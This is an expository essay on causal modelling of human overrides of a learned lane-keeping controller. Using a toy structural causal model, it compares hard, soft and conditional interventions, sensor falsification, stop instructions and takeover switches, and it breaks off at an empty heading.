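# Human override of a learned controller: causal intervention or change of input

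## Learned controllers, overrides and causal models

A human override occurs when a person makes a machine do something other than what its running automatic controller would have made it do. For example, a pilot might push the nose down against the autopilot, or a plant operator might shut a valve that the control software is holding open. Causal modelling, a body of methods from statistics and computer science, has a similar operation called an intervention, in which the modeller fixes one quantity in a system, regardless of what would normally determine it, and computes what follows. An override may not be an intervention in this sense, because a person can also change what a machine does by giving its controller something new to respond to, in which case the controller still produces the action.

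Suppose a lane-keeping car drifts to the right. The controller steers gently back, but the driver thinks this is too gentle and turns the wheel harder. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes for the approval of such cars, requires the assistance system to help keep the vehicle in a stable position in its lane and to let the driver override it or switch it off at any time. It defines a driver override as any driver action that temporarily intervenes on the assistance through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering controls. This definition specifies which controls the driver uses, but not what happens to the controller's own steering command when the driver takes the wheel. The electronics might discard that command, add the driver's effort to it, or pass the driver's effort to the controller as another reading.

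*Learning by Doing* (2022) defines a controller as a map from measurements to control inputs, such as from camera images to steering commands. Engineers also call this map the controller's policy, and in a learned controller it is produced by training. The requested action is the command the controller outputs, and the executed action is the command that takes effect. The two are usually the same. A person overrides the controller by doing anything at runtime that makes the executed action differ from the one the controller would otherwise have produced. A driver who turns the wheel can do this, and so can an engineer who feeds the controller a false sensor reading to make it steer harder.

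Writers on human oversight use "intervene" more loosely than causal modellers do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining the system, among other things. Only some of these change the action that is about to happen. The paper's category of real-time oversight, in which a person halts, modifies or overrides individual outputs before harm occurs, is the closest to override as defined here.

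### The lane-keeping car in four equations

A very small model is enough to state the problem. Let x be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, positive to the right. In one time step, four things happen:

- The sensor reports the position: o := x
- The controller computes a requested action from the reading: c := −0.5 · o
- The steering carries out the request: a := c
- The car moves sideways to its next position: x′ := x + a

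When the car starts at x = 2, the reading is 2, the controller requests −1, and the car ends at 1. The number −0.5 represents everything that training produced; a real controller would use a neural network with many parameters instead. In a real car, the steering angle also affects sideways position through speed and heading, rather than directly. The model omits these details because they don't affect what an override is.

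These four lines already form a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. (The noise terms here are zero.) Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, stresses that such an equation is an assignment from right to left and not a symmetric equality, hence the sign ":=". The direct causes of a variable are its parents. An arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, in this case a chain

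x → o → c → a → x′

together with one more arrow straight from x to x′, because where the car ends depends on where it started as well as on the steering.

The direction of the assignment carries information that is lost in ordinary algebra. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, Pearl (2009) illustrates this with a circuit made of a multiplier that computes Y = 2X and an adder that computes Z = Y + 1. If someone sets Y to 0, the multiplier no longer determines Y, so one replaces Y = 2X with Y = 0, keeps the adder's equation, and gets Z = 1. But the original two equations can be rearranged into an algebraically equivalent pair in which neither is "the equation for Y", and then there is no way to tell which one to replace. The controller's rule could likewise be rearranged as o = −2c, which is algebraically equivalent but false as a causal claim, because forcing the requested action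 to some value does not change the sensor reading.

Causal modellers write do(X = x) for replacing the equation for X with the constant x. On the graph, do(a = −2) removes the arrow from c to a and leaves every other arrow in place. The sensor still reports 2 and the controller still requests −1, but the request no longer affects a. The car moves by −2 and ends at 0.

This procedure assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism, so that one can change without the others changing. Pearl calls this autonomy, a term he borrows from early economists. The assumption is usually safe for a circuit board, but it needs to be checked for a car with a driver, because the other equations may also change.

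Beretta calls an intervention hard if it sets a variable to a constant. An intervention is soft if the new equation keeps at least one of the old arguments. Suppose the driver pushes the wheel so that the car always moves one metre further left than the controller commands: a := c − 1. From x = 2 this also gives a = −2 and an end position of 0, but the arrow from c to a remains, and a different command would have produced a different movement.

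### Seeing an action and forcing it

So far, the do notation could be treated as bookkeeping, but it becomes necessary when one tries to predict the effect of an override from records of the car driving itself.

Suppose that the car is 2 metres right of centre half the time and 4 metres right the other half. Left alone, it moves from 2 to 1 and from 4 to 2. An analyst who sees a = −2 in the log can work backwards along the arrows: only a car at 4 gets that command, so the car was at 4 and ended at 2. Now let the driver force a = −2 without regard to position. The forced action carries no news about where the car was. It is still as likely to be at 2 as at 4, and it ends at 0 or at 2, on average at 1. In symbols,

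P(x = 4 | a = −2) = 1, while P(x = 4 | do(a = −2)) = ½.

The first expression conditions on observing an action, and the second on performing it. In Pearl's example, finding the grass wet is evidence of rain, but making it wet is not.

In the lane model, reading the log causally gives the wrong direction of effect, which is worse than a wrong average. Whenever the controller is driving, a = −0.5x, so x = −2a and the next position, x + a, is −a. The harder the car steers left in the log, the further right it ends up, as if steering left moved it right. But if the action is forced from any fixed starting position, each extra metre of leftward correction puts the car one metre further left. The relation reverses because the starting position is a common cause of the executed action and the outcome. An intervention on the action removes the arrow into the action and changes nothing else in the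 system, as *Causality, mediation and time* explains for the general case.

This effect does not depend on the toy example's convenient numbers. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated controllers that hold a quantity at a set value against outside disturbances. In the simplest one, over a run of 1,000 seconds, the controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, which the controller does not sense, and 0.002 with the quantity it does sense and act on. The correlations were near their maximum size exactly where there was no direct causal link. A controller that works well cancels disturbances before they noticeably affect the controlled quantity, so its logs are a poor guide to what would happen if somebody overrode its output.

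The definition of an override also contains the words "would have produced", which go beyond seeing or forcing because they refer to this car on this occasion. Beretta describes how to answer such counterfactual questions: infer the noise from what happened, hold it fixed, change the equation of interest and recompute. Suppose a gust adds a term e to the car's movement, so that x′ := x + a + e, and the car, left alone at 2, ended at 1.3 instead of 1. Then e was 0.3. If the driver had forced a = −2 in that same gust, the car would have ended at 0.3. This is a stronger claim than an average over gusts, and it requires the equations, whereas the average requires only the graph and the probabilities.

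### Two ways to reach the lane centre

In the earlier example of the calm road with the car at 2, the driver can force the executed action to −2. Alternatively, an engineer with access to the sensor line can leave the steering alone and feed the controller the reading 4. The controller then applies its usual rule and requests −2, and the steering executes it.

| | Position x | Reading o | Requested c | Executed a | Next position |
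|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Driver forces a = −2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Controller receives o = 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

A passenger could not tell the two overrides apart from any starting point, because the car moves by −2 whether the driver holds the action at −2 or the engineer holds the reading at 4. The differences are all in the middle columns. When the driver overrides the controller, the executed action differs from the request, and the controller's −1 stays in the record. When the engineer changes the reading, the request and the executed action agree, but the reading does not match the road. The −1 that the controller would have requested is not in the record and would have to be recomputed. Is that a difference in kind, or only a difference in where along the chain someone acted?

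The do notation alone can't separate an intervention from a change of input, because both acts can be written in it. The driver's act is do(a = −2). The reading also has an equation, o := x, which the engineer has replaced with o := 4, so the engineer's act is do(o = 4). Pearl distinguishes "normal" changes to a circuit from "abnormal" ones. Changing an input from 0 to 1 is normal, and the circuit's ordinary input–output equation covers it. Setting an internal signal to 0 or swapping one gate for another is abnormal, and analyzing it requires the circuit diagram. For the lane-keeping car, the classification depends on which system we consider. A reading of 4 is normal for the controller alone, since its rule covers 4 as well as 2, but abnormal for the whole car at position 2, where the sensor's equation gives a reading of 2.

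The word "input" can obscure the difference between intervening on a controller's action and changing its input, because it has several meanings. Control engineers use it for what the controller sends to the machine, so *Learning by Doing* describes a controller as mapping measurements *to* control inputs. Causal modellers tend to use it for variables with no parents in the model, which *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* says "play the role of inputs to the system". This section uses a third sense, in which a change of input means that something the controller receives takes a new value while the controller's own rule stays in force.

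### What has to be decided

Calling an override an intervention makes two separate claims. One is that the act sets a variable, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In the model, this is true of do(a = −2) by stipulation, but on a real steering column it is a physical claim that can be false. Kennaway argues that setting a variable regardless of its other causes requires blocking or overwhelming all of them; otherwise one has only added another disturbance. A driver who pulls against a motor that keeps pulling back may only be adding a disturbance in this sense. The claim therefore needs criteria for what counts as an intervention. It also needs to name the variable, since an act can set the reading without setting the action.

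The other claim is that the setting comes from outside the system's dynamics. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) points out that in the standard formalism, features of the model do not cause the interventions, although in practice an agent's own picture of the situation determines which intervention it performs. The driver, for example, takes the wheel because the car is 2 metres off centre, so x, which is in the model, is a cause of the override. Pearl concedes that if the model includes the entire universe, interventions disappear, because the manipulator and the manipulated are no longer distinct. An intervention can therefore be called external only after someone has chosen which part of the world to study.

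Researchers draw the boundary of the causal model in different places. *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots from human corrections, includes the person in the model. A binary variable represents whether the human intervenes, and the probability of intervening rises as the human's own action looks better than the one expected from the robot. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) puts only the environment inside the boundary and treats an agent's actions as hard interventions on it, which set the affected variable to an exact value in place of its usual equation. If we model the lane-keeping car this way, with only its position inside the boundary, the controller's routine −1 and the driver's −2 are both interventions, and an override replaces one with the other.

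## Which overrides set a variable and which change an input

One can find which variable an override sets by comparing the car's equations before and after the override. Pearl defines an intervention as replacing one variable's equation with a constant while "keeping all other mechanisms undisturbed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*).

An override can fall short of an ideal intervention on a variable in two ways. It may leave the variable's old equation partly in force, as when a driver adds a push to whatever the controller commands. Or it may change another variable's equation, as when taking the wheel also changes how the car brakes.

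### Hard, soft and conditional interventions

Holding the wheel at a = −2 is a hard intervention, and the steady push a := c − 1 is a soft one. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) calls this kind of push a shift intervention, because it adds a fixed number to the equation for a and leaves a's parents unchanged.

Real drivers rarely do either for long. Someone who takes the wheel and watches the road steers by position, for example with a := −x, which brings the car to the centre in one step from anywhere. This removes the arrow from c to a, as a hard intervention would, but also adds an arrow from x to a. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) classes such a rule as a conditional intervention and treats it, like a hard intervention, as a special case of replacing a mechanism. *Scalable and Versatile Identification for Hierarchical Structural Causal Models* (2026)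 uses a narrower definition, in which a soft intervention may use a non-constant function but may not add causal connections, so the driver's rule does not qualify. Whether the driver has bypassed the controller depends on whether c still appears in the equation for a, and here it does not. At any single moment, the driver's action also matches a hard intervention, such as do(a = −2) when x = 2.

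Papers use the labels "hard" and "soft" differently. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) lists "surgical", "ideal", "independent" and "structural" as other names for hard interventions, and "dependent" and "parametric" for soft ones. Its hard interventions remove the influence of a variable's parents but may leave the variable random, so a driver whose hands shake around −2 still makes a hard intervention. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) uses "soft" for the case where setting one variable also changes others. Below, "soft" has Beretta's meaning.

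*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) adds a further operation, called an interventional, which makes a new mechanism out of the old one. It differs from a soft intervention when two people act on the same wheel. Suppose the driver and an instructor each push one metre to the left. If each push were a soft intervention that replaced the equation with a := c − 1, the second would repeat the first and the car would still move by −2. In a real car the pushes would probably add up, as they do if each is an interventional that subtracts one from whatever the existing equation gives. The equation would then be a := c − 2, and the car would move by −3.

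When two hard interventions set the same variable, the later one overwrites the earlier one, and when they set different variables, their order doesn't matter. Geiger and colleagues prove that soft interventions on single variables follow the same rules, but that interventionals in general don't. Engineers can therefore quickly check an override by applying it twice. If the second application changes the result, the override is modifying the controller's command rather than replacing it.

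### Woodward's conditions

Pearl's definition describes what happens to the model. The philosopher James Woodward, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, states conditions on the act itself. Call the act I, its target X and the outcome of interest Y. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

- I causes X;
- I switches off X's other causes, so that I alone determines its value;
- I affects Y only through X;
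- I is independent of Y's other causes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry combines the first two requirements into one and splits independence into two. Nothing that affects Y by a route that bypasses X may cause I, and I must not change the values of Y's other causes. If a driver grabs the wheel because the car is off centre, the override may not be independent.

The requirement that an intervention I affect Y only through X excludes placebo effects. In Woodward's example, an experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect on their disease, but receiving the treatment helps them recover. The experimenter's act therefore affects recovery, but not through the drug.

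Woodward defines an intervention with respect to a particular outcome, so the same grab of the wheel can be an intervention on the steering with respect to lane position but not with respect to stopping distance. He also states his conditions without mentioning the link from X to Y. Pearl's "all other mechanisms" seems to include that link, which is awkward if the intervention is meant to find out whether the link exists. Under Woodward's version, an engineer can verify that a clamp fixes the steering before knowing how the steering affects the car.

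Woodward also distinguishes writing a new value into an equation from an intervention, which must be possible in some sense. He interprets "possible" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* give the example of an infinitely brief impulse, whose effects physicists can calculate although presumably no real device can deliver it. An override must meet a stricter standard because a person has to perform it at runtime with the equipment at hand. For example, a production car may have no port for setting a number z deep inside its steering network, even though do(z = 2) is easy to write.

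### Six overrides of the lane-keeping car

The model from the previous section needs a few more variables before it can represent all the ways of overriding the controller. Let the controller have an internal activation z, which is a number that the network computes on the way from reading to command. Let it also have a memory m that stores the latest reading, and an instruction line s that is normally 0 and becomes 1 when someone sends a stop instruction. The equations are now:

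- o := x
- m := o
- z := 0.5 · o
- c := −z if s = 0, and c := 0 if s = 1
- a := c
- x′ := x + a

With s = 0, the car behaves as before. From 2, the controller requests −1 and the car ends at 1. The table shows what six overrides do from the same starting point.

| Override | Variable set | Arrow cut | Mechanisms left running | Stored reading m | Requested c | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
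| Replace the command at the actuator | a = −2 | c → a | all but a := c | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Falsify the sensor reading | o = 4 | x → o | all but o := x | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Send a stop instruction | s = 1 | none | all | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Set the internal activation | z = 2 | o → z | all but z := 0.5 · o | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Swap the policy | none; c gets a new rule, c := −o | none | all but the old rule | 2 | −2 | 0 |
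| Cut power to the steering motor | a = 0 | c → a | all but a := c | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The stop instruction changes s, an input that has no causes in the model, so there is no arrow to cut. Every mechanism keeps running, and the car stops steering only because the controller's rule turns s = 1 into a command of 0. This response is an assumption of the model. In a learned controller, it may come from training, like the rest of the rule. If training had produced a controller that halves its command when s = 1, the same instruction would give a command of −0.5 and the car would end at 1.5.

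Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks routinely set activations, but they do it to test explanations, not to steer cars. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats a small network as a causal model in which each layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's. Setting a neuron to zero is then a hard intervention on that neuron, and replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a simpler formula is a soft one. Patching, which copies an activation from another run, replaces the value for one pass through the network, so someone using it to override the car would have to repeat the patch at every time step.

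The person would also have to know what the activation does. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum in a particular activation before adding the third. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, that intermediate sum would be 4 and the output 9. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum would be 9. If researchers copy that activation from the second run into the first, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. If it does, they have some evidence for the hypothesis. Setting z = 2 in the lane-keeping car is the same kind of swap, since 2 is the value z would have had at a reading of 4. In a real network, as Geiger and colleagues point out, a concept may occupy overlapping groups of neurons, in which case no single activation corresponds to z.

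In a policy swap, the replacement network may not contain anything like z, so it is simplest to treat the path from reading to command as one equation, c := −0.5 · o, and replace it with c := −o. The swap is a soft intervention on c because the arrow from o to c remains. Unlike a held wheel, the new policy keeps responding to the road, and a reading of 4 would produce a command of −4.

A modeller could also represent the policy as a variable that is normally caused by training. Swapping the policy would then be a hard intervention that sets this variable and cuts the arrow from training. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, encodes causal models similarly by making each variable's current mechanism part of the system's state. Whether a policy swap is a hard or soft intervention therefore depends on what the modeller represents as a variable.

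If the steering goes straight when its motor has no power, cutting the motor's power is a bypass that can only produce a = 0. The controller still outputs −1, but the motor can't carry it out. Cutting power to the controller's computer instead disables the equations for m, z and c together. The steering might then return to the centre or keep the last angle it received, depending on its design. An "off" button can therefore perform different interventions in two cars that look the same to the driver.

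Herrmann (2026) gives an everyday example in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. A self-parking car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver can take over the controls, which sets the executed action. She can tell the system to change direction at a greater distance from the obstacle, which alters its rule. Or she can stand between the tree and the car so that it turns sooner, which changes the system's input.

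Standing in the way changes the input without creating a false reading, since the sensors correctly detect a real obstacle. Repainting the lane 2 metres to the left would do the same to the lane-keeping car. The car would then really be 4 metres from the centre, and it would steer by −2. Herrmann counts all of these as interventions because each temporarily changes the behaviour of an automated process. His term therefore covers both setting the action and giving the controller something to respond to.

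### Whether a change of input is also an intervention

Changing an input is an intervention by the formal definitions. Geiger and colleagues describe giving a network a particular input as intervening on its input variables, and the Stanford AI Lab interprets providing an input the same way. The engineer who falsifies the reading o meets the same requirements as the driver at the wheel. Her signal causes o, stops o from depending on the road, and affects the car's next position only through o.

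It is therefore useful to classify overrides by which variable the person sets and how much of the controller's learned rule lies between that variable and the executed action. In a bypass, none of the rule lies between them. A false reading or a stop instruction passes through the whole rule, and a set activation passes through only the part of the network after it.

The engineer arguably sets the action too, though less directly, because a reading of 4 gives a = −2 wherever the car is. Cohen defines when something an agent does in the world counts as an intervention, which he argues existing frameworks leave open. He calls an action effective at setting a variable if the variable ends up at the same value whatever the starting state. Holding the wheel at −2 is effective because a is −2 from both 2 and 4, but pushing the wheel by one metre is not, because it gives −2 from 2 and −3 from 4.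 Falsifying the reading is also effective, at least as long as nobody sends a stop instruction.

But Cohen calls an action a surgical intervention only if it invalidates exactly one mechanism and installs a new one for the target variable, and the new one survives other actions. He uses "mechanism" to mean a rule that predicts one variable from others and stays correct under many actions. In his example of a robot playing with dominoes, the rule that one domino knocks over its neighbour still holds if the robot removes dominoes elsewhere in the row, but not if it puts a barrier between the two.

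The false reading invalidates o := x but does not affect a := c. If someone then sends a stop instruction, a changes from −2 to 0, whereas a would stay at −2 if the wheel were held. The engineer has therefore made a surgical intervention on the reading but not on the action. Woodward's requirement that the act switch off the target's other causes leads to the same conclusion, because s is another cause of a and still affects it.

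This also suggests a test for people who can't see the equations. They can apply the override, vary everything else that normally affects the action, and check whether the action changes. If it does, something upstream still affects it.

### What a person cannot do through the controller

Suppose a cap limits the controller's output to 1.5 in either direction. If the car starts at x = 2, a reading of 3 produces a command of −1.5 and the car ends at 0.5. Readings of 4 and 400 produce the same command. No reading can bring the car closer to the centre than 0.5 in that step, but a driver who forces a = −2 brings it to 0.

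Any change of input takes effect before the controller's rule does, so it can only produce commands already in the rule's range. Cohen uses the same fact about functions when he notes that acting before a process can narrow the set of possible outcomes but never widen it.

Where the cap is applied determines which overrides it affects. If it is in the last step of the controller, setting z = 2 also yields only −1.5, but a new policy need not have the cap. If the limit comes from the steering motor, a driver whose command goes through that motor can't exceed it either, and would need a mechanical connection to the wheels to exceed it.

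The cap may also have a good purpose, such as preventing violent swerves. A bypass has a wider reach than an override through the input, but it loses the protection that the input override keeps.

A false reading also goes everywhere a true one would. In the model, the memory stores 4 although the car was at 2. One step later, the sensor correctly reports that the car is at 0. If the controller estimates the car's sideways motion from the last two readings, it gets −4 instead of −2. After a bypass, the memory holds 2, so the estimate is correct.

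The logs have the same problem. An analyst who trusted the logged reading of 4 would conclude that a command of −2 moves the car by 4 metres. Setting z = 2 has the same effect on the steering but avoids this problem because it leaves the memory unchanged. Geiger and colleagues describe path patching, a research method that confines a change to chosen connections inside a network, but a person at the wheel cannot use it.

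Finally, the engineer has to know which reading to send. She found the value 4 by solving −0.5 · o = −2, but nobody can do this by hand for a network that takes camera images. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute its command for a given image, but finding an image that produces a desired command requires a search, which may fail. Suppose training had produced a rule that treats readings above 3 as sensor faults and responds with 0. The engineer's reading of 4 would then leave the car at 2, and no reading would produce −2.

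A driver who takes the wheel bypasses the controller, so she doesn't need to know which input produces which command, but she still has to judge when the controller is likely to go wrong. Herrmann argues that she needs some understanding of the system. In his parking example, she should know whether the car ignores the soil around the tree because no sensor covers it or because the system misinterprets the data.

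### Overrides with side effects

Cohen's condition that an action invalidate exactly one mechanism is easy to violate. Suppose that taking the wheel of a car disconnects the whole assistance computer, including brake assistance. Let b be 1 when brake assistance is on and 0 when it is off, and let the stopping distance in metres be y := 40 − 10 · b. The driver who takes over sets a = −2 but also sets b = 0, which raises the stopping distance from 30 to 40 metres.

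This takeover overrides the mechanisms for both steering and brake assistance, so it is not a surgical intervention on the steering. In Pearl's notation it is do(a = −2, b = 0), and modelling it as do(a = −2) gives the wrong stopping distance. Under Woodward's conditions, the answer depends on the outcome, because an intervention on the steering must affect the outcome only through the steering. The takeover meets this requirement for lane position, provided that brake assistance doesn't move the car sideways, but fails it for stopping distance, which it affects through b. Someone who compared stopping distances with and without takeovers would attribute to the driver's steering ten metres that the missing brake assistance caused, much as a careless experimenter would credit a drug with a placebo effect.

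All of these verdicts depend on which variables the model includes. The six-equation model has no brakes, so the same takeover passes every test in that model. Cohen states that an action is surgical only relative to a set of mechanisms. Engineers who want to rely on do(a = −2) therefore have to look for other functions that share a switch, a power supply or a software mode with the steering. Herrmann's taxonomy of interventions has a separate level for this problem, where users influence a process while aware of the side effects on others.

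If engineers find such a shared function, they can separate it from the takeover, or leave the two linked and model both effects. Separation makes the override easier to predict, but it isn't always what the driver needs. If she takes the wheel because the assistance computer is faulty, she probably wants it to stop controlling the brakes as well.

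## Whether the override comes from outside the system

The equations so far have no driver in them. When she takes the wheel, do(a = −2) records her effect on the car, but nothing in the model makes her do it. A modeller can put her in, and can then argue, premise by premise, that she never intervened at all:

1. A takeover has ordinary causes. The driver grabs the wheel because she sees that the car is off centre.
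2. Ordinary variables can represent it. Let the switch variable h be 1 when the driver has the steering and 0 when the controller has it, and let m be the driver's manual command. The steering's equation becomes a := (1 − h) · c + h · m.
3. A takeover changes the values of h and m. It leaves this equation and all the others as they were, so it cuts no arrow.
4. An act that gives variables new values and leaves every equation in force is a change of input.

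On this argument, an override is only a change of input. With the car at 2 and the controller requesting −1, the new equation gives a = −1 when h = 0, and a = −2 when h = 1 and m = −2. The same equation covers both cases, so an override doesn't require replacing it.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, apply a version of this view to human–AI systems in general. They model such a system as an oracle machine, a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, here the human, and continues with the answer. Interventions that the program never asked for also count as answers, because "computationally, it makes no difference what precipitated the human input". They treat even an emergency stop as a symbol that the human writes on the machine's tape and the machine reads before it halts. They add in a footnote that what prompted the intervention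 does matter when someone evaluates safety.

### Pearl's and Dawid's regime variables

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, credits Pearl with pioneering explicit intervention variables in 1993, and says Pearl seems to have largely abandoned them soon afterwards. Dawid's own version of this switch is a regime indicator F, which is 1 if someone makes a patient take a treatment, 0 if someone withholds it, and "idle" if the choice is left to whatever would normally determine it.

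Dawid also distinguishes the treatment a patient was selected for from the treatment applied. The two are the same in the idle regime. Otherwise, the patient gets the treatment F specifies. Replacing the selected treatment with the requested action c, and the applied treatment with the executed action a, gives the equation above. The idle regime corresponds to h = 0, and any other value of F corresponds to h = 1 with m equal to that value.

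But F has no probability distribution, because Dawid reserves it for a decision that somebody is free to make. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) describes such an indicator as having "the logical status of a parameter, rather than a random variable". A parameter has no causes in the model, so the model cannot include the driver's reasons as causes of F, which premise 1 requires. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) instead adds such indicators to the model as random variables, with background knowledge about what causes them, and the argument needs a model of this kind.

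In either kind, flipping the switch does not change the controller's request. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) says that both frameworks it compares make the same assumption, that intervening on a treatment does not affect the treatment the patient would otherwise have had. Dawid notes that in medicine nobody can usually observe this value after an intervention. The car is easier to study because an engineer can log the controller's request during a takeover.

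### What the two models agree on

One can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion. Setting h = 1 in the larger model gives a = 0 · c + 1 · m = m, whatever c is. A one-metre change in the controller's request changes the executed action by 1 − h metres, which is one metre when h = 0 and zero when h = 1. In the smaller model, do(a = m) represents the same fact by removing the arrow from c to a. Dawid draws the corresponding arrow dashed because it is removed whenever someone intervenes.

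The weak point is premise 4, which doesn't specify what h and m are inputs *to*. They are inputs to the steering, and the controller receives neither of them. A takeover is therefore not a change of input in the sense used here, because it doesn't give the controller anything new to respond to.

A defender of the argument could correctly answer that the stop instruction has the same algebraic form. With s in the model, the controller's rule is c := −(1 − s) · z, so when s = 1 the activation z has no effect on the request. A modeller who left s out would have to write the instruction as do(c = 0), so the choice of variables determines which acts need the do notation. But the instruction relies on the learned rule to respond, and it disconnects z from c while c still determines a. The switch h acts after that rule, in a part of the car that engineers designed. Changing which variables the model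 includes doesn't change which parts of the car can still affect the steering.

The equation for a is also a claim about how the hardware combines the two commands. If the electronics blend them equally, h is effectively 0.5 and the car moves by −1.5 when the driver asks for −2. The controller then keeps half its influence, so the takeover is a soft intervention in both models.

### When a recorded override matches do(a = m)

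Forcing the switch with do(h = 1, m = −2) gives the same next position from every start as forcing the action with do(a = −2). Records of takeovers are different because they contain only the occasions when the driver chose to act.

Add the gust e from the first section, so that x′ := x + a + e. Splitting each probability by starting position gives

P(x′ | h = 1, m) = Σₓ P(x′ | x, h = 1, m) · P(x | h = 1, m)

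P(x′ | do(a = m)) = Σₓ P(x′ | x, do(a = m)) · P(x)

In both lines the next position is x + m + e. The first factors are therefore equal if, at any given position, the driver's choice carries no information about the gust. The second factors are equal if her choice carries no information about the position. When both conditions hold, a recorded takeover predicts what a forced action would do.

Suppose there is no gust and the car is equally likely to be at 2 or at 4. Three drivers all use m = −2 but take over on different occasions:

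| When the driver takes over | Share of takeovers that start at 4 | Average next position after a takeover | Average under do(a = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a coin flip | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% of the time at 4, 10% at 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1 |
| Only at 4 | 100% | 2 | 1 |

The more the driver responds to the danger she sees, the worse her takeovers look. In the last row, the car ends up 2 metres off centre on average when she steers by −2, but half of that distance comes from her choosing to take over in bad cases. A causal reading of the row would wrongly attribute all of it to the steering.

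Choosing the moment of takeover by coin flip isn't enough if the driver then looks at the road to decide how to steer. If she takes over at random but steers by m = −x, every takeover with m = −2 started at x = 2 and ended at 0, whereas do(a = −2) still gives an average of 1. Both h and m have to be independent of the danger.

*Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) lists two standard assumptions about added variables of this kind: no variable in the system causes them, and none shares an unmodelled cause with them. A driver who reacts to x violates the first assumption, and one who reacts to a gust that the model omits violates the second.

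If the driver reacts only to position, comparing cases with the same position solves the problem. Takeovers that start at position 4 end at 2, and so does a forced action of −2 from 4. Dawid calls a variable that makes this comparison valid a sufficient covariate. On his definitions, the driver's habitual takeovers would arguably belong to the idle regime along with the controller's own steering, because their timing depends on an uncontrolled source. An intervention would require someone else to impose an action regardless of her habits.

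### Checking the Intervention Independence theorem

Woodward's fourth condition, that an intervention be independent of the outcome's other causes, rules out the driver who reacts to danger. A recent alternative, from *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026), does not always rule out this driver. The paper studies how to correct language models that mistake correlation for causation, which requires knowing when an agent's own actions count as interventions. An action on X satisfies the paper's condition, Intervention Independence, if the agent's control signal determines it, independently of X's parents and noise term. Chang and Geng's theorem states that for any such action, the outcome has the distribution it would have under do(X = x).

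This is false if the action is an event with causes of its own. Suppose a gust pushes the car 2 metres to the right half the time, whatever its position, and the controller has no wind sensor. The driver sees the trees bending and takes over with m = −2 exactly when a gust is coming. She satisfies Intervention Independence, because her choice is independent of the controller's request, which is the only parent of a in the original model, and a has no noise term. But when she takes over, the car ends at 3 on average, because the gust cancels her steering, while do(a = −2) gives an average of 2.

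According to the proof, the action disconnects X from its usual equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. That is right, but it doesn't follow that the gust is as likely as usual when the driver acts. If "action" means replacing the equation itself, the theorem is true, but then the independence condition is unnecessary.

Independence from a's original parents is not sufficient, because the takeover adds a new parent, h, and the gust reaches a through h. The condition looks sufficient because, in the original model, every common cause of a and x′ reaches a through one of a's parents.

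The condition can also be too strict. Suppose the sensor has random glitches and the driver takes over with m = −2 whenever the display flickers. Her choice depends on something that affects c, so it fails the condition. But the glitches are unrelated to position or wind, so her takeovers match do(a = −2). Woodward's condition gives the right answer in both cases because it concerns causes that affect the outcome without going through the action. The problem doesn't arise in Chang and Geng's simulation because the hidden common cause there is a parent of X, which their condition covers.

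### Deciding which acts count

An analyst who judges takeovers by their results, without asking why the driver acted, can dismiss any result that contradicts the analyst's prediction. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this problem with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that forcing B to 5 will not change A's distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts only the attempt that matches her prediction.

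Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this kind of interpretation, every model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experimental test. An analyst is using this kind of interpretation if she predicts an average of 1 after takeovers, observes 2, and declares that those takeovers "weren't real interventions on the steering". Her explanation may be true, since a driver who takes over only at 4 produces exactly this result. But it needs evidence other than the failed prediction, such as a test of the switch or a record of what the driver could see.

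In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) ask what would justify treating an ordinary action as an intervention. In one example, a science-fiction author considers switching to romance because a causal model predicts higher sales. The model relates a book's genre to its sales, but many steps separate intending to write a romance from having a bookseller classify the result as one, and this author may write romance badly.

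They think it is often unreasonable to assume that outcomes respond to one's own actions just as they did in past data. A more plausible assumption is precedent, which means that someone has already done anything one could do and the data include the consequences. Precedent can justify the interventional reading if the data also show a suitable conditional independence and the causal mechanisms are independent of each other in a technical sense. A log of steering commands between −2 and 2 might provide precedents for do(a = −2), but not for a driver who wrenches the wheel by −6.

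### Gates and switches

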